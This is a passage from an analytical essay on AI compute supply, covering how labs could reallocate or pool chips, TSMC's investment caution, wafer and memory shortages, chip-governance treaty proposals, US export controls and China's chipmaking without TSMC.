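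Smaller labs have less compute to move from serving customers to research. Research took 79% of spending on compute at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and 95% at Z.ai in the first half of that year, according to the two Chinese developers' accounts. If Z.ai dropped all its customers, it would have about 5% more compute for research.

The chips that serve customers may be spread across many data centres, which makes them hard to use for a single large training run. But large runs use only a small part of research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments, basic research and generating artificial training data, much of which a lab can do on smaller clusters. A lab could also make its final runs four times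 larger without new chips by raising their share of research compute from 10% to 40% and cutting the compute for other research by a third.

AI systems that do research strengthen the case for moving chips from serving customers to research, because they can run on the same chips. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A lab short of chips might gain more from running thousands of these agents itself than from selling access to them to other companies.

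However, customers pay for the research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). A lab that stopped serving customers would lose that revenue and still have to pay for the chips it rents.

Some labs could afford this for a while. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing for its stock market listing, notes that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. According to Epoch AI, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the money would cover those expenses, though not salaries, for more than three years without any revenue.

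Anthropic has also promised to buy about $800 billion of compute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that these commitments could strain the company's finances if demand slows, since its customers can leave at any time. If Taiwan stopped producing chips, cloud companies could not supply capacity that depended on chips not yet made, and Anthropic would presumably not have to pay for it. The risk would instead come from contracts for chips already running, if a recession drove customers away.

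A chip shortage would raise the revenue a lab gives up for each chip it moves from serving customers to research, but it would also raise what the remaining inference chips earn. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output already appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and the hourly price of a GPU rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May. If a shortage doubled prices, a lab could move half of its inference chips to research and still take in as much money as before. A partial shift therefore looks quite practical, at least for a lab whose customers could still pay.

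### Pooling several companies' chips

No single lab has more than a modest share of the world's compute. Epoch AI gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Lab | H100 equivalents, median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
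| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they had about 6.1 million, well under half of what was running. Smaller developers and companies running openly available models used some of the rest. Google and Meta also use very large numbers of chips to choose which advertisements and posts people see.

A lab could take over some of this compute by paying for it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by its competitor xAI, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI reports a price of up to $15 billion a year for this and part of a second site. But the room for such deals is limited. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. If the total stopped growing and their compute kept quadrupling every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, they would be using all of it in less than a year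 and a half. They would probably have to stop much earlier, because Google and Meta would want to keep compute for their advertising systems, which appear to be very profitable.

A government could order existing compute moved to the leading AI company faster than the market would move it. In one ending of the *AI 2027* scenario, the US president uses the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct private industry, to move compute from trailing AI companies to the leader, whose share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%. The motive in the story is a race with China rather than a chip shortage, but the method would work in a shortage too.

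To estimate the gain, we assume that OpenAI used half of its compute, about 870,000 H100 equivalents, for research at the end of 2025. The table compares that with three larger research projects and shows how long a lab would normally take to grow by the same amount, either at OpenAI's recent fourfold rate or at the 2.6-fold rate of the world's total compute.

| Project | Compute for research | Times OpenAI's research compute | Equivalent growth at 4× a year | Equivalent growth at 2.6× a year |
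|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops serving customers | 1.7 million | 2 | 6 months | 9 months |
| The five labs pool everything and serve nobody | 6.1 million | 7 | 17 months | 24 months |
| The US government takes every AI chip in the country | 11.5 million | 13 | 22 months | 32 months |

No government is likely to attempt the last of these, which would shut down much of the internet's advertising along with every AI product, but it is useful as an upper limit.

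These gains come only once, because after the five labs had pooled their chips, there would be no sixth lab of similar size to add. A lab that kept quadrupling its compute every year for three years would have 64 times as much, which no amount of pooling could match. If its compute grew only as fast as the world's, it would have about 18 times as much after three years, and pooling on the largest scale would provide most of that increase.

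Pooling would also help less than the table suggests if progress comes mainly from many separate experiments. The five labs already run those experiments, so pooling would save only the computing time they spend on duplicates. It would help much more if the next advance needs a training run too large for any single lab.

The practical obstacles may be smaller than they look. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs all need different software, but Anthropic already rents all three. Getting rival companies' researchers to share their methods would probably be harder, and without those methods the chips would be of little use to a project.

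All this supports the optimists' view mainly if powerful AI is close. If a lab were a year of compute growth away from some capability, a lasting stoppage might cause little delay, because pooling could supply the missing compute. If the lab needed five more years of growth, pooling would supply only the first year or two.

### Other foundries and older processes

A reader told Allyn-Feuer and Sanders that Samsung was close behind TSMC and that Intel was about two generations back. But the GPUs Samsung had recently made for Nvidia were mostly for gaming. TSMC made the A100, the GPU that AI companies wanted.

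Even so, a chip one or two generations old is still useful. TSMC made the A100 on a 7 nm process and its successor, the H100, on a 4 nm one. By Nvidia's specifications, about 3.2 A100s match the speed of one H100 on 8-bit calculations, and together they use about 1.8 times as much power. Data centres draw roughly twice the rated power of their chips. With electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the older chips would therefore cost about $800 more a year to run for each H100 they replaced. An AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so this extra cost would matter little to buyers in a shortage. The extra power might also be available, because data centres planned for chips that never arrived would have some to spare.

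Manufacturing is the bigger problem. The A100 and H100 are almost the same size, so a foundry limited to the older process would need about three times as many wafers to produce the same compute. Part of the difference comes from improvements in Nvidia's design, so a new chip on the old process would do better than the A100 did. The foundry would also need far more packaging, because each chip has to be joined to its own memory. A foundry two generations behind, with a tenth of TSMC's advanced wafer capacity, could therefore supply much less than a tenth of the lost compute.

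Other foundries also depend on Taiwan, as Schneider argued. The clearest case is advanced packaging, most of which is done by Taiwanese companies. Samsung and Intel have their own packaging methods, but would have to expand their packaging and their fabs at the same time.

AI chips can avoid advanced packaging by using ordinary graphics memory on the circuit board instead of HBM beside the processor. Nvidia already sells a data-centre GPU of this kind, the L40S. Its memory bandwidth is about a quarter of the H100's, which makes it a poor choice for training the largest models but good enough for many smaller jobs. Foundries outside Taiwan could make similar chips for customers to use, freeing the better ones for research. This would help, but there would still be a shortage of wafers.

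### A surge of wartime spending

Governments at war spend heavily on technology, and some of the money would go to AI. This spending might speed up AI progress more than the loss of chips would slow it. In late 2025, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, a play-money prediction market on which effect would be larger, gave an 18% chance that a war would bring AGI sooner. Only about 15 people had traded on it.

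A market with so little trading is only slightly better evidence than a small poll. One trader with a modest stake could move the price a long way, and other traders have little reason to correct it. If there is no war, the market is cancelled and everyone gets their stake back, but that could take decades because trading runs until 2070.

The market's settlement rules are also a problem. If war comes before AGI, the creator plans to settle the market using a question about the date of AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The market would then measure how forecasters changed their minds, perhaps as much because of the latest AI model as because of the war. The creator is also open to changing the rules. The 18% shows little more than that the few people who bet mostly expected the damage to chip supply to matter more.

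One commenter there made an argument that is better evidence than the price. The commenter wrote that a war over Taiwan would probably be short, or at least too short for military research to make up for the disruption to chip supply. The commenter also noted that the expectation of an invasion was already speeding up work on drones. Some wartime money would probably go to drones, and better drones would not necessarily lead to better frontier models. Armed forces would also want AI chips for intelligence and planning, so they might take compute away from the labs.

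Money is not AI companies' main shortage either. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of American output and roughly as much as the US defence budget. Doubling that spending during a stoppage would mostly raise the price of existing chips.

Government money would be more useful for keeping labs open after their customers and investors left. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, all of one leading lab's compute would cost a government about $40 billion a year. The lab could then stop selling to the public and use all its chips for research.

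## The view that TSMC's cautious investment already slows AI

AI companies wanted more chips than they could buy in 2026, even though Taiwan's fabs were running normally. Some analysts blame TSMC for building too few fabs a few years earlier. If they are right, relying on one company already delays AI, even without a war or blockade.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson made this case in *TSMC Risk*, published in Stratechery in January 2026. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had all told investors that they could not meet demand for AI computing. Yet TSMC had cut its spending on fabs and machines in both 2023 and 2024, after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had set off the AI boom. Thompson concluded that TSMC had come to believe in the boom later than its customers, and that its caution had slowed them down.

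### Why TSMC gains little by building early

A fab costs its owner almost as much idle as full, so TSMC bears the loss if it builds one that nobody needs. If it builds too few, its customers lose sales, but most of them will wait because they have nowhere else to go.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI companies will fill a new $20 billion fab. A full fab would earn a profit of $30 billion over its life, and an empty one would lose the whole $20 billion. A foundry with strong rivals would lose the $30 billion to them if it didn't build, so building early is worth 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 20, or $15 billion. A foundry without rivals can wait until demand is certain and lose only the first few years of profit, say $6 billion, so building early is worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 20, or −$1.8 billion. Both foundries have the same forecast, but only the one with rivals builds early. Customers might lose far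 more than $6 billion while they wait, but TSMC doesn't bear those losses.

Thompson therefore thinks begging TSMC for more chips is pointless. In his view, TSMC will take more risk only if it fears losing orders to Samsung or Intel, so the big AI companies should accept the cost and trouble of helping one of those two become a real alternative. TSMC would then build more fabs, and the rival's fabs would add to them.

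Customers could also take on the risk themselves by paying for fabs. Elon Musk is planning one, called Terafab. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in October 2026 that the company was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, but insisted that TSMC would have to run the plant. TSMC is also buying small stakes in its customers. *TSMC plans investments in Anthropic, OpenAI* (Chen, 2026) reports that it will invest up to $500 million in each. The total is less than 2% of TSMC's capital spending for the year, too little to change the calculation above.

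TSMC's accounts show how its spending has changed. The 2026 row uses the company's latest plan and sales forecast.

| Year | Capital spending | Revenue | Spending as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $30 billion | $57 billion | 53% |
| 2022 | $36 billion | $76 billion | 48% |
| 2023 | $30 billion | $69 billion | 44% |
| 2024 | $30 billion | $90 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $41 billion | $122 billion | 33% |
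| 2026 (plan) | $60–64 billion | about $176 billion | about 35% |

TSMC first planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026 and later raised the plan to $60–64 billion. On 15 October it raised its sales growth forecast to 44% but left the spending plan unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). The midpoint of the higher range is about 50% more than TSMC spent in 2025. Thompson, writing before TSMC raised the plan, had expected spending to rise 32%.

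However, TSMC is investing a much smaller share of its revenue than it did in 2021 and 2022, partly because it now earns more from each wafer. It held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, so it has the money to invest more. Either it is still being cautious, or it can't buy machines any faster.

### Why new spending takes years to produce chips

Wei said in January that a new fab takes two to three years to build. He expected TSMC's 2026 spending to add almost nothing to supply that year, a little in 2027, and much more in 2028 and 2029.

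Builders first have to finish the cleanroom, the dust-free hall that holds the machines. Epoch AI estimates that the machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Engineers then install them and work on the yield, which brings the total to about two years even for a major upgrade of an existing fab. Epoch AI estimates four to five years for a new fab, because it also counts permits and preparation. TSMC's second fab in Arizona fits the longer estimate. The company announced it in December 2022, has finished the building, and is installing machines. It expects to start production in the third quarter of 2027.

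Announcements are therefore a poor guide to supply. TSMC began work on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026 but has given no date for its first chips, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). TSMC's plans for Arizona now total $265 billion. (President Trump said $365 billion at the ceremony, but TSMC corrected the figure.) By September, Taiwan's government had approved only $44 billion of TSMC's US investment since late 2020, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026).

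### Sharing out too few wafers

TSMC could not have met demand in 2026 by spending more that year, so it had to decide which customers would get less than they wanted. The worst shortage was at 3 nm. Phones and personal computers had used most of TSMC's 3 nm wafers until then, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In 2026 Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD moved their main AI chips to 3 nm, along with many of the processors and networking chips that go in the same servers.

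In March, Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They write that TSMC favours AI customers because AI chips are large and expensive and the leading labs have committed to buying compute for years ahead. But *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a May report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes TSMC as keeping capacity for steady customers such as Apple even when they pay less. It also cites press reports that TSMC refused requests for more capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which designs AI chips with Google and other companies.

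Wei defended this in December. *科技巨頭爭搶晶圓產能 魏哲家直言「台積電一片都不剩」* (何, 2026) reports that he told customers at the Arizona ceremony that Apple, AMD and Nvidia were all friends of TSMC, and asked what the others would do if one of them got everything. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had asked for more wafers in her own speech.

The policy can reduce the supply of AI chips. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 3 nm wafers meant for phones in 2026, about 109,000, could instead make about 0.7 million of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs, if there were enough memory and packaging. By Nvidia's specifications, one Rubin does about as many 8-bit calculations as eight H100s. The switch would add about 5.6 million H100 equivalents, about a sixth of the 33 million that companies probably bought in 2026.

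CNAS says AI companies that run short of compute can limit how much customers use, raise prices, cut research, train smaller models or offer a worse product. Most of its examples concern customers. Anthropic tightened its usage limits at busy times in March 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that his company was holding back features and models for lack of compute. The evidence on research is thinner. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's most intense internal conversations were about which teams got compute, which suggests that some research is delayed.

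Executives have a reason to talk about shortages, since investors like to hear that a company can't keep up with demand. CNAS has a reason too, because it uses the shortage to argue against selling AI chips to China. But rental prices also suggest a shortage. An H100 cost more to rent in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, even though much better chips had since come out.

### Was TSMC wrong to be careful?

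Thompson himself calls TSMC's caution "extremely rational". Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment would be "a big disaster". Chipmakers had made that mistake recently, during the COVID-19 shortages, when customers ordered the same chips twice to be sure of getting enough. Manufacturers expanded to meet those orders, and some were left with idle factories when the extra demand disappeared.

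Customers still have a reason to exaggerate their orders. A company that expects to receive two-thirds of its order can order 50% more than it needs and still get enough. Wei said in November 2025 that demand for advanced chips was about three times what TSMC could make, but that figure may have included orders that customers would not have paid for in full. Even in December 2026, 何 reports, fears of weaker AI demand caused the main American index of chip shares to fall 6.4%.

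Thompson's account also omits TSMC's spare capacity. According to CNAS, the company was using only about 70% of its 3 nm capacity in early 2025 and did not fill it until late that year. Extra 3 nm fabs built in 2023 would probably have stood partly idle at first. AI chips then mostly used older processes, and they were held back by packaging in 2023 and by power for data centres in 2024 and much of 2025. TSMC's low spending therefore probably did little to slow AI before late 2025.

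It is also hard to call TSMC slow now. It is bringing five 2 nm fabs into production in 2026, about twice its earlier pace of expansion, according to the technology news site TechNode. On the October call, Wei said TSMC was building nearly 20 plants worldwide. The company normally stops adding capacity at a node once it reaches its target, but it has made an exception for 3 nm:

| New 3 nm fab | Planned start of production |
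|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

In the meantime, TSMC is converting 5 nm machines to make 3 nm chips. It said it was too early to give a spending figure for 2027, but 张 cites analysts' forecasts of $75–90 billion. TSMC's board approved about $146.6 billion of investment during 2026, more than twice the year's spending plan, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC’s 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026). TSMC will spend it over several years. The expansion won't spread the risk of a stoppage much beyond Taiwan, because TSMC plans to build 13 of its next 18 or 19 advanced chip and packaging plants there.

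### What limits AI chips at the end of 2026

In January Wei said the bottleneck was "TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption". Power has not become the main limit since. TSMC sent its own staff to check construction and electricity supply at American data centres, and Wei said in October that the results were good. TSMC has good reason to check carefully, because its fabs would sit idle if its customers lacked the power to run their chips. Individual companies can still run short of power. According to CNAS, Microsoft was more worried about energy than chips in late 2025.

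Wafers are still in short supply, but Wei now blames the companies that make TSMC's machines. He told customers in Arizona that he had no more wafers to give them, and pointed out the heads of ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research in the audience (Shilov, 2026, *'Remember his face'*). He had also complained about late machines in June, and said the manufacturers blamed parts shortages (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

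Wei has an incentive to blame somebody else, but ASML supports his account. It said in October that it would supply fewer machines than customers wanted in both 2027 and 2028, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Elfogyott a TSMC szabad gyártási kapacitása* (2026). Thompson's argument may also apply one step further up the supply chain, to ASML. The company has no competitor for its most advanced machines, and it had little reason to expand while its biggest customers were cutting their budgets. TSMC's caution in 2023 and 2024 may therefore partly explain why it can't get machines now.

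Memory is in as short supply as wafers. Chuang (2026), in *Compute is no longer the AI bottleneck. Memory is*, argued in July that memory had become the main limit on AI, and OpenAI's chief operating officer had said the same in March. By November the shortage was bad enough that Nvidia had asked TSMC to consider making memory, according to a report quoted in *TSMC, the ‘Fed of AI’, Eyes Memory* (Parekh, 2026). SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030.

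Sources disagree more about packaging. Chiam and colleagues called it "tight but easing" in March, and argued that TSMC had no reason to build more packaging capacity than its wafers could fill. But in July, Chen's *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (2026) still listed packaging among the causes of Nvidia's shortages. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) predicts that both wafers and packaging will stay tight through 2027 and 2028, and says Broadcom is also short of optical parts and circuit boards.

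Wafers and memory probably both limit production for now, because more of either would soon run into the shortage of the other. The supply of machines limits how fast TSMC can increase wafer output over the next two years. A bigger budget would therefore have helped more in 2023 than it would today.

### Would stronger rivals have meant more chips?

Suppose stronger competition from Samsung or Intel had worried TSMC and led the industry to spend more. In a modest version, TSMC would have kept its spending at the 2022 level for the next two years, which would have cost about $12 billion more. At $20 billion for a fab that processes 40,000 wafers a month, that would pay for another 24,000 wafers a month, or about 290,000 in 2026. A 3 nm fab probably costs more, so this likely overstates the extra capacity. At about six Rubins per wafer, based on figures from Chiam and colleagues, the extra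 wafers would make about 1.8 million Rubins, or 15 million H100 equivalents.

Those GPUs would need memory, and the memory makers had cut their investment too. Chiam and colleagues estimate that if sales of phones, computers and other consumer devices fell by 25%, the memory saved would equal nearly 80% of the year's demand for HBM. But HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so the freed capacity could make only about 20–27% more HBM. A 10% fall, closer to what they expected, would allow about 8–11% more. The table is based on the assumptions that AI chips increase in proportion to HBM and that the world would otherwise have 50 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026, growing by a factor of 2.6 each year.

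| Memory available for the extra chips | Extra H100 equivalents in 2026 | Growth gained by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| As much as they need | 15 million | 3 months |
| What a 25% fall in consumer sales would free | 8 million | 2 months |
| What a 10% fall would free | 3 million | 3 weeks |

The lower figures are more realistic unless the memory makers had also seen the boom coming. Chiam and colleagues think the memory makers had already planned for a fall of 10–15%, in which case even the last row may be too high. By this estimate, TSMC's caution had set the world's AI compute back by a few weeks to three months by the end of 2026. That delay is costly to companies that could have sold the computing, but it is far shorter than the delay people expect from losing Taiwan.

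It is also unclear whether rivals would have caused the extra spending. Three companies compete in memory, which is the kind of market Thompson wants for foundries, and CNAS reports that they too invested less in 2023 and 2024. They were losing money then. More than 20 companies made memory in the 1990s, but repeated gluts drove most of them out of business, so the survivors have learned to be careful. Howell (2026) warns in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that the present shortage could end in another glut.

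Competition might still have helped, because foundries have a stronger reason than memory makers to build early. Memory makers sell similar products, so oversupply hurts all of them. A foundry customer needs years to move a design to another company's process, so a foundry that loses an order may lose the customer for a long time. But a rival ready for 2026 would have needed Nvidia or Google to start designing for its process by about 2023, when TSMC still had capacity for them. Splitting the orders would also have slowed each foundry's progress on yield.

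### Forecasts of slower growth

The shortage could matter more after 2026, because AI companies have grown partly by outbidding phone makers for wafers, and few are left to take. Going from 60% to 86% of TSMC's 3 nm output gives AI companies about 40% more wafers even if TSMC adds no capacity. Taking the remaining 14% would increase their supply by only another 16%. After that, they can get more 3 nm wafers only as fast as TSMC adds capacity. The 2 nm fabs will help, and TSMC expects to more than double their capacity in 2027. But Apple and other phone makers want those wafers too.

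Suppose better chip designs raise the compute from each wafer by 40% a year. The amount of AI compute added each year has been growing about 2.5-fold annually, so AI companies would need about 80% more wafers each year to keep that up. If TSMC could add only 30%, the amount of compute added would grow about 1.8-fold annually instead. After two years, AI companies would get about half as much new compute per year as they would have at the old rate.

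Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, predicts a sharper slowdown. It estimates that annual growth in the world's AI compute has fallen from 3.4 times to about 2.2 times and will fall to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of limits on extreme ultraviolet lithography. However, it measures compute by the electricity that data centres can supply. Newer chips do more calculation with the same power, so actual compute would grow faster than these figures.

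Its figures also suggest that lithography would allow more data-centre growth than the forecast predicts. The assumed total of about 700 lithography machines by 2031 would be enough to make chips using 780–870 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031 if the machines made nothing else. In the forecast, data centres reach only about 370 gigawatts. Lithography would limit them to that level only if more than half of the machines' capacity went to other products, which might happen if phone and computer makers kept their share.

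Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with a different argument. It estimated that every tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the time between deciding to build and having the chips, as labs go from renting GPUs to needing new data centres, then power plants and finally fabs. It also expected investors to wait for the results of each step before paying for the next. It therefore moved its forecast for the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

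Investors have so far been less patient than Epoch AI expected, and the industry's spending has kept rising quickly. But growth in the world's total compute has already slowed from 3.3 to 2.6 times a year, and the fabs that could speed it up again will not produce many chips before 2028.

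## The view that governments can use the chokepoint to set the pace

TSMC may have slowed AI by a few weeks or months without meaning to. Governments that controlled the supply of chips could deliberately slow it by much more. Some AI safety researchers want governments to slow AI worldwide, to gain time to make it safe. The United States has so far tried to slow only China, and the results are the best evidence of how well restricting chips works.

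### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for controlling AI through its hardware. Developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are hard to withhold because anyone can copy a file, whereas a chip is a physical object that the seller can refuse to ship. Large training runs are also hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Finally, officials can measure compute more easily than the quality of an idea.

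AI chips are unusual among expensive machines because so few companies make them. A government that wanted to track every AI chip could start at the packaging lines of TSMC and a few other companies. The record-keeping would be modest, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, while phone makers sell more than a billion phones a year. Packaging plants would give each chip an ID, owners would report sales and moves, and inspectors would check a sample of data centres against the register. A missing batch would suggest smuggling or a hidden cluster.

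Sastry and colleagues list an international chip registry and changing the overall pace of AI progress among their options. The 19 authors, five of them at OpenAI, disagreed about which options were desirable. A limit on chip production could have a large effect. The world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the past year. If a treaty held growth to 30% a year, the same increase would take more than three and a half years.

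The paper also sets out the risks. Better algorithms would let developers do more with the chips they were allowed, and whoever controlled the supply would gain a lot of power. Controls also give the target a reason to build its own supply chain or to retaliate. China could retaliate with gallium, a metal used in some chips, because, as Akimitsu found, it produces almost all of the world's supply.

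### Treaties to cap or register AI chips

Several proposals from 2025, summarised in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), would use this control to slow frontier AI everywhere. Haydn Belfield, who also worked on the 2024 paper, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, along with an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Ramiah and colleagues want a "Global Compute Pause Button", which would combine a chip registry, licences and built-in limits that stop a chip after a set number of calculations. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty under which countries would check on each other.

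Ansari, who teaches computing at the University of Chester, examined whether engineers could build what such treaties need. Some of it already exists. Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips each customer used and for how long, and software can tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, partly from how much power and network capacity the work uses. But nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to fool it.

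Limits built into chips are much further off. The circuits that count calculations would take up less than 1% of an H100, but nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centres. Even if work had begun when he wrote in April 2026, a treaty could not rely on these limits until some time between late 2031 and 2034.

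The second stage may take less than four years at today's growth rate, because chips less than two years old now supply about 85% of the world's AI compute. But a treaty that slowed production would also slow the replacement of older chips. If the stock grew by only 30% a year, chips less than two years old would supply about 40% of the compute, and inspectors would have to monitor the older chips in some other way.

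Ansari warns that by the time these tools are ready, chip production may have spread too widely for them to work. This depends on who owns the new fabs. BCG and SIA forecast that Taiwan's share of advanced capacity will fall to 47% by 2032, but TSMC will run some of the fabs that open elsewhere, and every leading fab outside China will probably still need ASML's machines. Inspectors could therefore still start with a handful of companies, though more governments would have to agree to admit them. A separate Chinese supply chain is a bigger threat, because China could refuse inspections.

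A freeze might hold for a few years even without China. The United States has perhaps 36 million H100 equivalents and China about 5 million, if their shares of the compute added since 2022 also apply to the total. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes 12–18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. If production rises steeply to that level and other Chinese companies add about a quarter more, China's total would pass the frozen US total around the end of 2030, probably before any chips with built-in limits were in wide use.

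### How the United States has used its control over chips

Companies in Asia make most advanced chips, but they use American machines and design software. The US government therefore claims the right to restrict who may buy those chips, even when the seller is not American. In 2020 it cut Huawei off from TSMC, which forced Huawei to move production of its Ascend AI chips to mainland China, according to Global Neighbours' *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China*.

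In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of AI chips above a set performance level, and of the machines for making them, to all of China. A year later it restricted more kinds of machine and extended the licence requirement for them to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The government added high-bandwidth memory to the restrictions in December 2024.

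The policy then loosened. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the outgoing Biden administration had announced four months earlier. In January 2026 the government began to consider licences for selling China chips such as Nvidia's H200, a more capable version of the H100, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that exporters had to certify, among other things, that the United States had enough of the chips.

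Abandoning the worldwide system may have left a gap. Quartz (2026) reported suspicions that Chinese AI companies had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, maintained that sales to foreign units of Chinese companies had needed licences all along (BIS, 2026).

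Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia's chips abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send AI chips anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or roughly three of Nvidia's 72-chip B300 racks.

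The limit is low enough to matter. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates the compute used in the initial training of Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Based on that estimate, the training would take 15 to 20 months on 760 H100s. Data centres that already supply more than the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

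It also makes foundries check their customers more carefully. They have to presume that certain advanced chips are for data centres, and therefore restricted, unless they can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster notes that they now have fewer ways to show this when the designer is not on an approved list. The US government has reason to be strict, because in 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC by buying through another company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. This happened even though TSMC was the supplier that officials most needed to watch.

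BIS (2026) describes the new rule as a way to stop companies evading the existing controls, and says it also wants other countries to adopt American technology. None of these rules aims to slow AI overall, and during a shortage they may barely affect the total supply. TSMC can sell every advanced wafer it makes, so the wafers that Chinese companies can't buy become chips for someone else. To slow the frontier, the United States would have to limit its own companies as well. It would also have to keep the limit in place for years, and its chip policy has gone from strict to loose and back to strict since the start of 2025. (The controls may also affect how likely a war over Taiwan is, which is a separate question.)

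### What China makes without TSMC

China is the nearest thing to a test of developing AI without TSMC. Before export controls, Nvidia had about 90% of China's market for AI chips, according to an earlier analysis by Epoch AI. Chinese companies now increasingly depend on chips that Huawei designs and SMIC makes.

SMIC can't buy machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, so it prints its finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and leaves more room for error. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin GPU. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm before the end of the decade.

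Poor yields have affected Huawei's designs. In one of Epoch AI's examples, 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, which by the usual formula implies about 0.26 fatal defects per square centimetre. At that rate, only 18% of the 665-square-millimetre processors in Huawei's 2025 AI chip, the Ascend 910C, would work if SMIC made them. Huawei used processors of about 400 square millimetres in the next model, the Ascend 950, and 35% of those would work. The smaller design would give Huawei twice as much working silicon from each wafer, though less in each chip.

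On 8-bit calculations, the Ascend 950 is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei does better on some other measures. The table compares Nvidia's B300 with the 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory.

| Measure | B300's advantage over one Ascend 950DT | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 2 times | Epoch AI |
| Answering users' requests | about 3 times | Cunningham |
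| 4-bit calculations per dollar | 3.4 times | Epoch AI |
| 4-bit calculations | 7 times | Epoch AI |
| Training large models | 8–10 times | Cunningham |

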